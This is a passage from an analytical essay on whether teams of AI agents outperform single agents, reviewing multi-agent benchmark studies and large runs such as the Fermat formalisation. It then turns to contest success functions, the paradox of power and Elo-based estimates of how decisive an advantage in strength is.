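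Other models limit how far software can improve but not how many researchers can work at once. Davidson and Houlden assume that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. A limit like Trammell's on how many researchers can work at once would lower both figures if it took effect early, but not if companies could already use far more agents than they have.

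The choice of formula can decide the answer before any data are considered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, compares two formulas. If the speed of progress is proportional to *A* raised to any power above 1, technology becomes infinite in a finite time. If the speed is proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, growth also accelerates, but technology stays finite at every date. The two formulas can give almost the same results over a limited range. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested the usual research equation only against growth rates of a few per cent a year, and that it may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour.

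Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the penalty directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. He proposes speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train fastest. Every group would start from the same program, so ideas would be equally hard for all of them to find, and differences between groups would reflect λ rather than φ. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise. The results might be too optimistic for larger models, because a small one trains in minutes, so agents can try many ideas in a day.

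The history of NanoGPT could provide evidence that is easier to get. If programmers' past improvements to it work equally well in any order, a larger team could have found them all at the same time. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to discover them one after another, and more researchers would have saved much less time.

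## What happens when AI agents are added to a team

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people because every member of a team can be a copy of the same model, and researchers can give the same task to teams of different sizes. Trammell's proposed test with NanoGPT relies on this, and other groups have already run similar experiments using puzzles, web searches and software tasks.

The results depend heavily on what stays fixed as the team grows. If five agents share the computing budget that one agent had, the experiment measures how much dividing the work reduces performance. If each agent gets that full budget, it measures what a company gains by paying for five agents instead of one. Comparing five agents that communicate with five that work alone on the same problem measures what communication adds.

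### One budget divided among several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as single agents. In some teams the agents never communicated. In others they talked to each other directly, worked under a coordinator, or did both.

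On financial analysis, teams under a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. These changes are relative, so if a single agent scored 30 per cent, the largest gain would raise its score to about 54 per cent and the largest loss would cut it to 9 per cent. The difference is consistent with the task graphs, since several agents can examine a company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, but a plan is closer to a single chain of steps.

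Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, as they had less left to gain and still had to coordinate. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that never communicated amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor was 4.4 for agents under a coordinator, which could catch mistakes before combining their results. The 45 per cent threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The model was better for choosing between team structures, and correctly predicted the best one in 87 per cent of new cases.

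These losses show how much work a team wastes when it has no more resources than one agent. A company with spare chips would normally give each new agent its own budget, so a 70 per cent loss here doesn't mean adding agents would make the company's results worse.

### Information scattered across a team

Some problems involve more information than one model can read at once, so agents have to divide it. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by giving each agent part of the data for a problem and requiring every agent to report the answer for the whole. The experiments covered 30 tasks, three freely available models and teams of 2 to 100 agents, with the amount of data growing in proportion to team size.

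The researchers compared each team with a single agent that could see all the data:

loss from coordination = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even pairs of agents performed 15 to 49 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams of 50 performed 80 to 100 per cent worse on the two harder kinds of task. Performance fell much less on simple tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, than on tasks such as sorting, where any agent may need information from any other. With the best of the three models, the success rate on simple tasks stayed above 40 per cent even with 100 agents, but on the hardest tasks it was zero with 50 or more.

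The agents were often close to the answer. On the simple tasks, the best model scored 88 per cent on a measure that gives credit for partly correct work, but only 62 per cent of its answers were fully correct. The agents had exchanged most of the information but failed to combine it. A simple program could sort the same numbers without error, so agents that can write and run programs on shared data may avoid many of these errors.

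Agents may also fail to share information. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents different pieces of information and a stream of tasks that each needed four pieces. Asking for or sending a piece carried no penalty, and the agents were all told to maximise the group's output. Over 20 rounds, agents run by a simple program that always asked for pieces, sent them when asked and immediately submitted finished work completed 204 tasks, or about 20 per agent. Teams built from eight language models completed between 12 and 161. The best team did the work of about eight perfectly cooperative agents, and the worst did less than the work of one.

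More capable models did not reliably cooperate better. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the ideal output, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50 per cent. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent. Its agents could therefore do the tasks, but often did not send what others needed. A small bonus for each truthful reply improved the results of models with this problem. Part of the loss therefore comes from how developers train and instruct the agents, and developers can reduce it without changing the size of the team.

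Newer models may be better at pooling what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

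### What a larger team costs

A team of AI agents can use several times as many tokens as one agent and still do worse. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with six published team designs on 3,302 questions from ten standard tests. All ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The single agent answered 76.7 per cent of the questions correctly. One team design, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, reached 79.7 per cent with 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points below the single agent. One of those five, ChatEval, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent.

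On 371 arithmetic problems, discussion in ChatEval replaced the first agent's right answer with a wrong one 36 times and corrected its wrong answer only 6 times. Yet the same design beat the single agent by 22 points on a test of following detailed instructions. On a set of research questions that required tools, a different design scored 46.7 per cent against the single agent's 37.6 per cent and used 28 per cent fewer tokens, though Fu and colleagues ran that test only once. The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how a team will perform, because teams differ so much in how they divide the work and choose a final answer.

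In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) kept the design fixed and varied the number of agents from 1 to 32. The teams built eight kinds of web application. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose. This does not show that eight is the best team size, because tokens per agent measure neither the quality of the application nor the time it took to build. Total token use kept rising with team size. For example, if one agent uses a million tokens and each of eight agents uses half a million, the team appears twice as efficient by this measure but uses four times as many tokens to build the same application.

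Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) measured quality, cost and time. Single agents and teams each built the same 50 web applications. In each team, a lead agent could hand parts of the job to as many as five others at once. The quality score is the share of tests that the finished applications passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team | Time, one agent | Time, team |
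|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 min | 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 min | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 min | 174 min |

Only the gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Each setup ran once, so the test could have missed smaller gains. For Opus at maximum effort, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.4-point loss to an 8.3-point gain.

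The teams cost more mainly because every agent had to keep rereading the specification and its own notes. The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application among the others within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote a shared plan first, then sent out builders and testers one group after another. Much of the work therefore remained sequential, and the teams finished later than a single agent, a delay that Brooks's law says can happen in human projects. For Sol, setting a single agent to a higher reasoning effort raised the score more than adding agents did, but that agent took three times as long as the medium-effort team.

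OpenAI has published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, found that total token use grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.54 on a software security test and 0.72 on difficult web searches. Sixteen agents therefore used about 4.5 times as many tokens as one on the security test and 7.4 times as many on the searches. According to curves they fitted to the success rates, moving from one agent to 16 reduced failures on web searches by about 60 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting, but by only 27 per cent at the highest. On the security test, it reduced failures by between 7 and 17 per cent. Each curve is fitted to only three team sizes, so it is a poor guide to what 1,000 agents would do.

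### Teams that build on each other's discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from communication. Identical agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 played games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games in which the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The agents played the same game at the same time, with no assigned roles. They posted findings, failures and scores in shared files, and could copy an approach that had clearly worked better than their own.

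A game counted as solved if any agent completed every level. Teams of three solved 4.6 per cent of games, while the best of three independent agents solved 1.4 per cent. Matching the team took 13 independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0 per cent, which took 33 independent agents to match. Communication therefore let each team match about four to seven times as many agents working alone.

A single agent solved fewer than 1 per cent of the games, so a team of five was more than eight times as successful. That is a clearly superlinear scaling exponent of at least 1.3. One reason is that independent copies tend to get stuck in the same places, as the correlation formula suggests, whereas when one agent in a team gets past an obstacle, the others can start from there. In one game, none of 64 single agents succeeded, so a few more attempts would probably have failed too, but teams of five solved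 it 65 per cent of the time.

The exponent also depends on how the researchers defined success. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and a modest improvement on each level can produce a large improvement in a score that counts only complete solutions. Teams of five came within five levels of finishing in 64 per cent of trials, compared with 53 per cent for the best of five independent agents. In seven of the 25 games, communication slightly reduced the average furthest level reached.

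Two conditions seem to matter. Each agent needs a large enough budget to explore before its discoveries can help the others. Independent agents were ahead of teams until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, and teams whose members had only a fifth of the normal allowance of moves did worse than one agent with the full allowance. The agents also need clear feedback, such as completing a level, so that they copy improvements and not mistakes. On a set of computer tasks with less reliable feedback, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as teams to reach the same solve rate.

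The benefits extended to longer tasks with a clear score. In one task, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945 after three hours, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. On that team, one agent suggested placing each tile where it touched the most others, but its program was slow. A second agent rewrote the program to make the search fast enough to use, and a third extended it to count contact with the rectangle's walls.

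In another task, four agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits as much as they could without making it less accurate. The best version they produced together was 1,957 bytes. Independent agents got no lower than 3,160 bytes, and the best known human version was 2,461 bytes. The team trailed for about the first hour, so a test that ended within that time would have favoured the independent agents.

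### Searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether coordination helps agents find security flaws. It gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to examine 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. The team found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

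The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, but the independent agents had to search within the core directories, and about half of the team's findings lay outside them. Within those directories, the team and the independent agents used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Most of the apparent efficiency gain therefore came from letting the team choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have allowed agents working alone to do.

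Together, the searches found 275 different flaws. The team found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If those 21 were typical, many flaws in the core directories remained undiscovered. The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. Large searches of this kind could have nearly proportional returns until the remaining flaws become rare or hard to detect.

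The choice of model seemed to matter more than coordination. A team of the same size running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### A thousand agents on one program

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams while keeping the model and the time limit fixed. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and had six hours to rebuild an existing program by observing how it behaved, without access to its source code or the internet. They had no coordinator, so each agent announced which part it was taking, tested its work, merged it into the shared program and then chose another part.

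Across five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 per cent with 8, 26.5 per cent with 32 and 28.8 per cent with 128. On one of the programs, the document converter Pandoc, it rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 per cent with 128, but only to 55.1 per cent with 1,024. About a thousand times as many agents passed about 1.6 times as many tests, which is a scaling exponent of 0.07.

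An exponent that low probably understates how much more work the larger teams did. The agents probably passed the easier tests first, and the score cannot exceed 100 per cent. The largest team also took about an hour and three-quarters to reach its full size of 1,024 agents, because Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that.

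The gains in speed were larger. On Pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by 60 minutes and 8 agents by 90 minutes. One agent had still not done so after two hours. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which means speed rose with the number of agents to the power of about 0.4. The checkpoints are too far apart for a precise estimate, and only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the 30-minute mark.

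Large teams of agents cannot always combine their work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, the share of code changes that made it into the finished game fell steeply as the team grew. At 80 agents, those teams proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, most of which were left out. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on shared files. All the games were bad, including those from teams with a chief executive or assigned roles.

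Similarity between copies can also cause crowding. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted only 117.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes equations

Some of the most impressive results come from large runs that have no controlled comparison. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a run in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) for $20,000. The run shows that a team can complete such a project, but not how much longer one agent or four would have taken.

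Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem twice, writing out every step of the proof so that a computer could check it, and these two runs come closer to a comparison. In the original run, according to Anthropic, dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The project succeeded after they began using a shared graph that showed which statements depended on which and which were ready to prove.

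In November 2026, Anthropic described a second run with 1,000 agents in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). It took 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run, and used a third as many output tokens. If the original team had 50 members, this would give a scaling exponent of about 0.74, but that figure would be misleading because much more than the number of agents had changed.

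The second team ran an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also gave it 47 lemmas that the first team had proved and a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 steps towards it. The first team had to work out much of this structure as it went along. With the statements fixed in advance, many agents could start on different parts of the proof at once. However, the second team did not have the specialised software for sharing proofs or a researcher's guidance.

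The second team was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens, about 2 billion instead of 6 billion, and produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. The newer model and the head start probably explain much of the drop in tokens. Tokens per hour rose only threefold even though the team was perhaps 10 to 40 times as large, so the average agent must have written far fewer tokens an hour than in the first run, possibly because many agents were waiting for work or for the computer to check a proof.

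Hardware also limited the size of the team. In earlier trials, all the agents shared one computer, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, storage or processing power ran out. The team of 1,000 could run only because each agent had its own virtual machine.

About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that solutions in three dimensions can sometimes "blow up", a result described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A separate model then took 17 hours to formalise and check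 the proof.

The messages averaged 270 per agent, so most of the team's roughly 50 million pairs of agents cannot have written to each other directly, as in a very large company.

There is no smaller run to compare with, so we can't tell how much the number of agents contributed. The model was also new. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the company's best public model at the time, and reports that solving the problem cost millions of dollars. A hundred agents might have found the same proof in a few weeks, or never. OpenAI could test this by giving teams of 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and a comparable unsolved problem.

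### Speed or harder problems?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents speeds up work more than it helps solve harder problems. If he is right, five agents should finish sooner than one but solve few problems that one agent couldn't solve given five times as long.

The rebuilding of Pandoc fits this description fairly well. Sixteen times as many agents reached the same score about three times as fast, but even 1,024 agents left 45 per cent of the tests unsolved. The gain in the second Fermat run was also in speed, since its agents reproduced a result that a smaller team had already achieved.

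The ARC-AGI-3 experiments are harder to reconcile with Naam's view. Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the normal number of moves, as many as a team of five had in total. In one game, the single agent never finished, while the team finished in 15 per cent of trials. In the other, the team solved the whole game 65 per cent of the time, but no more than 10 per cent of single agents got past any given level. These results show that a team can sometimes solve what one agent can't, even with the same total number of moves. They don't show how often teams have such an advantage, because the researchers chose two games in which communication had helped.

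Teams may outperform single agents partly because today's agents work poorly alone for long periods. Zhan and colleagues found that a single agent rarely kept working for the full six hours, and they had to prompt it to continue. An agent may also get stuck on a bad idea, whereas a teammate can suggest a different one. If future models become better at detecting when they are stuck, the advantage of a team over a single long-running agent could shrink.

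Speed can also make a problem solvable in practice. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do at most as much work as one agent working continuously for about 100 years. Even if one agent could eventually have solved the Navier–Stokes problem alone, it could have taken up to about a century, which is too long for a company with a deadline or a country in a conflict. Naam's distinction matters more for problems that need an idea none of the copies would have, however long they worked.

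On problems of that kind, a better model probably helps more than a larger team. Teams of five agents running Sonnet 4.6 solved 8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily. OpenAI also set its unreleased model to work on all the other open Millennium Prize problems, including P versus NP. The agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on these and a few other questions, but P versus NP is still unsolved.

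## How an advantage in strength becomes a chance of winning

A team building a program or searching for security flaws usually has no opponent. In a war, a lawsuit or a chess match, the value of one side's effort depends on what the other side does. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as a situation in which the parties choose costly inputs that combine against each other, whereas a factory's inputs work together. Economists model conflict with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the strength each commits.

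In the most common version, the ratio form, two sides with strengths *x* and *y* have these chances:

chance that the first side wins = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest. Dividing the first side's chance by the second's gives a simpler formula for the odds:

odds of winning = (x/y)^m

| Decisiveness | Chance with a 10% advantage | With 2 to 1 | With 10 to 1 | With 1,000 to 1 |
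|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% | 99.999% | nearly 100% |

When *m* is 1, the odds of winning are proportional to strength, but the chance of winning isn't, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. If a side starts level with its opponent and keeps doubling its strength, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. The first doubling adds 17 percentage points and the fourth adds 5. A side that is already stronger therefore gains less and less chance of winning from each further doubling.

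The later doublings can still be worth having. A side with a 94 per cent chance in each contest has only about a 55 per cent chance of winning ten in a row. With 100 times its opponent's strength, it would win all ten about 90 per cent of the time.

One simple contest has an *m* of exactly 1. Suppose two companies compete to write the fastest program, and they make *x* and *y* independent attempts of the same average quality. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first company wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Extra attempts usually improve the best result only slowly, but any lead is enough to win, so a company that makes a thousand attempts against a rival's one wins 99.9 per cent of the time.

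### Ratios, differences and Skaperdas's axioms

The ratio form treats 2,000 soldiers against 1,000 the same as 2 against 1. In the main alternative, the difference form, only the gap in strength matters:

chance that the first side wins = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

*e* is about 2.718 and *k* sets the decisiveness. With *k* at 0.02, a side with 200 units of strength beats one with 100 about 88 per cent of the time, and so does a side with 1,100 against one with 1,000. The ratio form with *m* at 1 gives 67 per cent for the first matchup and 52 per cent for the second.

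Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything, so if both sides are unarmed, either can gain by arming. Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still has a 12 per cent chance of winning in the example above. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits open battlefields where both sides have full information and their weapons keep working. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted.

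The two forms also differ in when extra strength adds most to a side's chance of winning. In the difference form this happens when the sides are level, whereas in the ratio form it always happens while the side is still weaker than its opponent. With *m* at 2, each added unit brings a larger gain than the last only until the side is 58 per cent as strong as its opponent and has a 25 per cent chance of winning. With *m* at 1 or below, the gains shrink from the start.

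In *Contest Success Functions* (1996), the economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions lead to each formula. He started from requirements that apply to any number of contestants. Their chances of winning must add up to 1, and committing more must raise a contestant's own chance and lower everyone else's. The chances may depend only on the amounts committed, not on who commits them. A contest among some of the participants must follow the same rule as a contest among all of them, and its result must not depend on the strength of those who stay out.

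Together, these requirements mean that each contestant's strength determines a score, and its chance of winning is its share of the total score. Of the rules that fit this description, only the ratio form keeps the chances unchanged when everyone's strength is multiplied by the same number, and only the difference form keeps them unchanged when the same amount is added to everyone's strength.

These axioms make the assumptions clear, but they aren't evidence that real contests satisfy them. The requirement that multiplying both sides' strengths by the same number leaves their chances unchanged is particularly doubtful. A single slip can decide a fight of two people against one, but in a battle of 2,000 against 1,000, many such accidents may cancel out, which would give the larger side a better chance at the same ratio.

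### What makes a contest decisive

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, interpret *m* as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. In the model they describe, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor varies enormously, *m* is close to zero and the contest is almost a lottery, but if it hardly varies, *m* is very large and the stronger side nearly always wins. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper treats Lanchester's equations, a simple model of two armies shooting at each other, as the extreme case in which *m* is very large.

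A longer contest is usually more decisive because luck has more time to even out. Suppose one tennis player wins 55 per cent of points against another. The better player would win a one-point match 55 per cent of the time, but would win a match played to 51 points about 84 per cent of the time. If the players' strengths are 55 and 45, the longer match raises *m* from 1 to about 8. The effect depends on the points being independent, whereas an army that loses its supply base on the first day starts the second day at a disadvantage.

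Decisiveness also depends on how much skill or effort a contest can reward. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a thousand times as much thought gives neither an advantage. Concealment lowers decisiveness because a stronger force can't use its strength against people it can't find. A narrow mountain pass has a similar effect if only a few soldiers can fight there at once.

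Terrain can also favour one side regardless of its strength, and this effect is separate from decisiveness. Skaperdas and Vaidya use another parameter to represent this kind of advantage, which can also come from better technology. It multiplies the odds, (*x*/*y*)^*m*, by a constant. Suppose a defender on high ground wins three times out of four against an attacker of equal strength. The more decisive the contest, the less extra strength the attacker needs to reach even odds. It needs nine times the defender's strength if *m* is 0.5, three times if *m* is 1, and about 1.7 times if *m* is 2.

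### The paradox of power

So far, each side's strength has been fixed, but people choose how much of their resources to devote to fighting. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to fight and so devote a larger share of their resources to conflict. The richer side has more to gain from production.

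*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out equations for two sides that each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the ratio form determines each side's share of it. In the simplest case, the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce.

Suppose one side has 200 units of resources, the other has 100, and *m* is 1. If each chooses its best response to the other, both devote 75 units to fighting, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources. That leaves 125 + 25 = 150 units of production, which they split equally, so the richer side ends with the same income despite starting with twice as much. Both put the same amount into fighting because moving a unit out of production shrinks the shared pool by the same amount, whichever side does it.

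This complete levelling continues until the richer side has (2 + *m*)/*m* times the other's resources, which is three times when *m* is 1 and twice when *m* is 2. Beyond that ratio, the poorer side is already putting everything into fighting. With resources of 900 and 100 and *m* at 1, the richer side spends about 216 on fighting and the poorer side still takes 32 per cent of the pool, so the richer side has nine times the resources but only 2.2 times the income.

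The paradox no longer holds when conflict is decisive enough. With each side's resources unchanged and *m* at 3, the richer side ends with about nine times the other's income, which matches its initial advantage in resources. With *m* at 4, it ends with about 14 times as much.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

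The model also assumes that all income can be captured and that the richer side prefers producing to fighting. A country that can protect most of its income has less to lose from a poor but aggressive neighbour. If both sides believe their survival is at stake, they may commit everything they have. The poorer side's chance of winning is then 10 per cent if the richer side has nine times its resources and *m* is 1. The paradox is therefore a better guide to lobbying, strikes and border disputes than to a war for survival.

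### Estimates from battles

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted them to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 engagements in the Second World War. Hwang estimated *m* at 0.70 for the earlier battles and 3.42 for the later ones. With these values, a side twice as strong as its opponent would win about 62 per cent of the time in the seventeenth century and 91 per cent in the Second World War.

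The two estimates use different measures of strength, so the difference between them does not by itself show that war became far more decisive. The seventeenth-century data record numbers of soldiers. The Second World War data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, an index that also takes account of weapons and other circumstances. Factors that a measure of strength leaves out, such as artillery or training, act like luck in the formula and tend to lower *m*. Part of the difference between 0.70 and 3.42 therefore probably comes from better measurement. Both estimates are also quite uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for the seventeenth century and 2.1 to 4.7 for the Second World War.

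Hwang also built a formula that includes both forms as special cases. One of its parameters is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate from the seventeenth-century battles is 1.13, give or take about 0.4, which favours the ratio form there. The Second World War data can't be used to compare the two forms because they contain no absolute strengths from which to calculate a difference.

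Commanders' choices can bias such estimates. A general with fewer soldiers may accept battle only when he has some other advantage, such as better troops or a strong position, which makes numbers look less useful than they are. Jia and Skaperdas add that the course of a battle can change how much each side commits to it, as when the winning side holds back troops it no longer needs. Hindsight may also have biased the estimates, because military historians judged factors such as morale and leadership knowing who had won, though some evidence suggests this bias was not severe.

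### Computing power and Elo ratings

Games avoid many of these problems because programs can play thousands of times under the same rules, with exactly as much computing power as the experimenter chooses. Chess players and programmers measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference *D* between two players' ratings:

odds = 10^(D/400)

Here "odds" means one player's expected score divided by the other's, with a draw counting as half a point for each. A rating lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 means about 2 to 1.

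Suppose each doubling of computing power adds *g* Elo points. A player with *r* times its opponent's computing power has log₂(*r*) doublings more, and so a lead of *g* × log₂(*r*) points. The odds are therefore

10^(g × log₂(r)/400) = r^(g × log₂(10)/400) = r^(g/120)

This is the ratio form with *m* equal to *g*/120. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, *m* is 0.5, and a thousand times as much computing power gives odds of about 32 to 1.

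In 2021 Andy Jones trained many AI systems to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. Over a wide range, a system trained with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to an *m* of 1. He noted that this matches a contest in which each player draws random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its computing power, and the highest number wins, as with the two companies writing programs. The gains stopped once play was close to perfect.

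In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller ran a long series of matches in which the chess engine Komodo played a copy of itself that had half as much time. The first doubling of time, in very fast games, was worth about 144 rating points, while the eighth was worth about 51.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, on different amounts of hardware with the same thinking time per move. Going from one graphics chip to eight raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,890. Going from eight to 280, with 40 times as many ordinary processors, raised it only to 3,168.

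| Game | What increased | Elo points per doubling | Implied decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | training computation | about 120 | about 1 |
| Chess (Komodo) | time, first doubling | about 144 | about 1.2 |
| Chess (Komodo) | time, eighth doubling | about 51 | about 0.4 |
| Go (AlphaGo) | graphics chips, from 1 to 8 | about 236 | about 2 |
| Go (AlphaGo) | graphics chips, from 8 to 280 | about 54 | about 0.45 |

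The early gain in Go was steep, probably because a single graphics chip had to evaluate positions for 48 ordinary processors. Once that bottleneck was gone, 35 times as many graphics chips gave odds of winning of only about 5 to 1.

Multiplying a program's processors is at best as good as multiplying its time by the same factor, and the computer scientist Richard Segal measured the difference in 2010 with the Go program Fuego. Sixty-four parallel threads played almost as well as one thread given 64 times as long, but only when the program marked a line of play as temporarily unattractive while a thread was examining it. Without this, the threads examined too many of the same lines, and adding more than about eight brought no further benefit. More cores also failed to make up for a worse program. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen, running on one machine with four processor cores, beat Fuego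 on 80 cores and MoGo on 640.

The best chess engines now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. An engine can't win with more computing power if its opponent already plays well enough to draw, so organisers of engine tournaments choose unbalanced openings to get decisive results. A small Elo gain at this level is weak evidence about whether an engine finds better moves with extra computation, because it may find them in positions where a slightly worse move also draws.

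### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents had a day to vote on each move, and four young players published recommendations for them. Participants debated the options on a message board and analysed them with computers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

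The World team played far better against Kasparov than its typical member could have. If that member had a rating of 1,500, Kasparov, rated about 2,850, would have been favoured by more than 2,000 to 1. The improvement came mainly from shared analysis, since a vote alone would have kept the mistakes that weak players had in common. The World's tenth move, for example, was a new idea from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who went on to organise much of the analysis. Late in the game, a delay kept her recommendation from reaching the voters in time, and they chose a weaker move.

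A larger crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, in a game with a shuffled starting position. The two games show that tens of thousands of people with a message board can come close to matching one exceptional player. They can't establish how strength grows with the number of voters, or whether 50,000 people did better than the best 50 of them would have done alone.

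### How much skill makes up for missing pieces

Chess also lets us compare an advantage in skill with an advantage in material. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. A player who gives up a knight starts with 36, about 8 per cent less.

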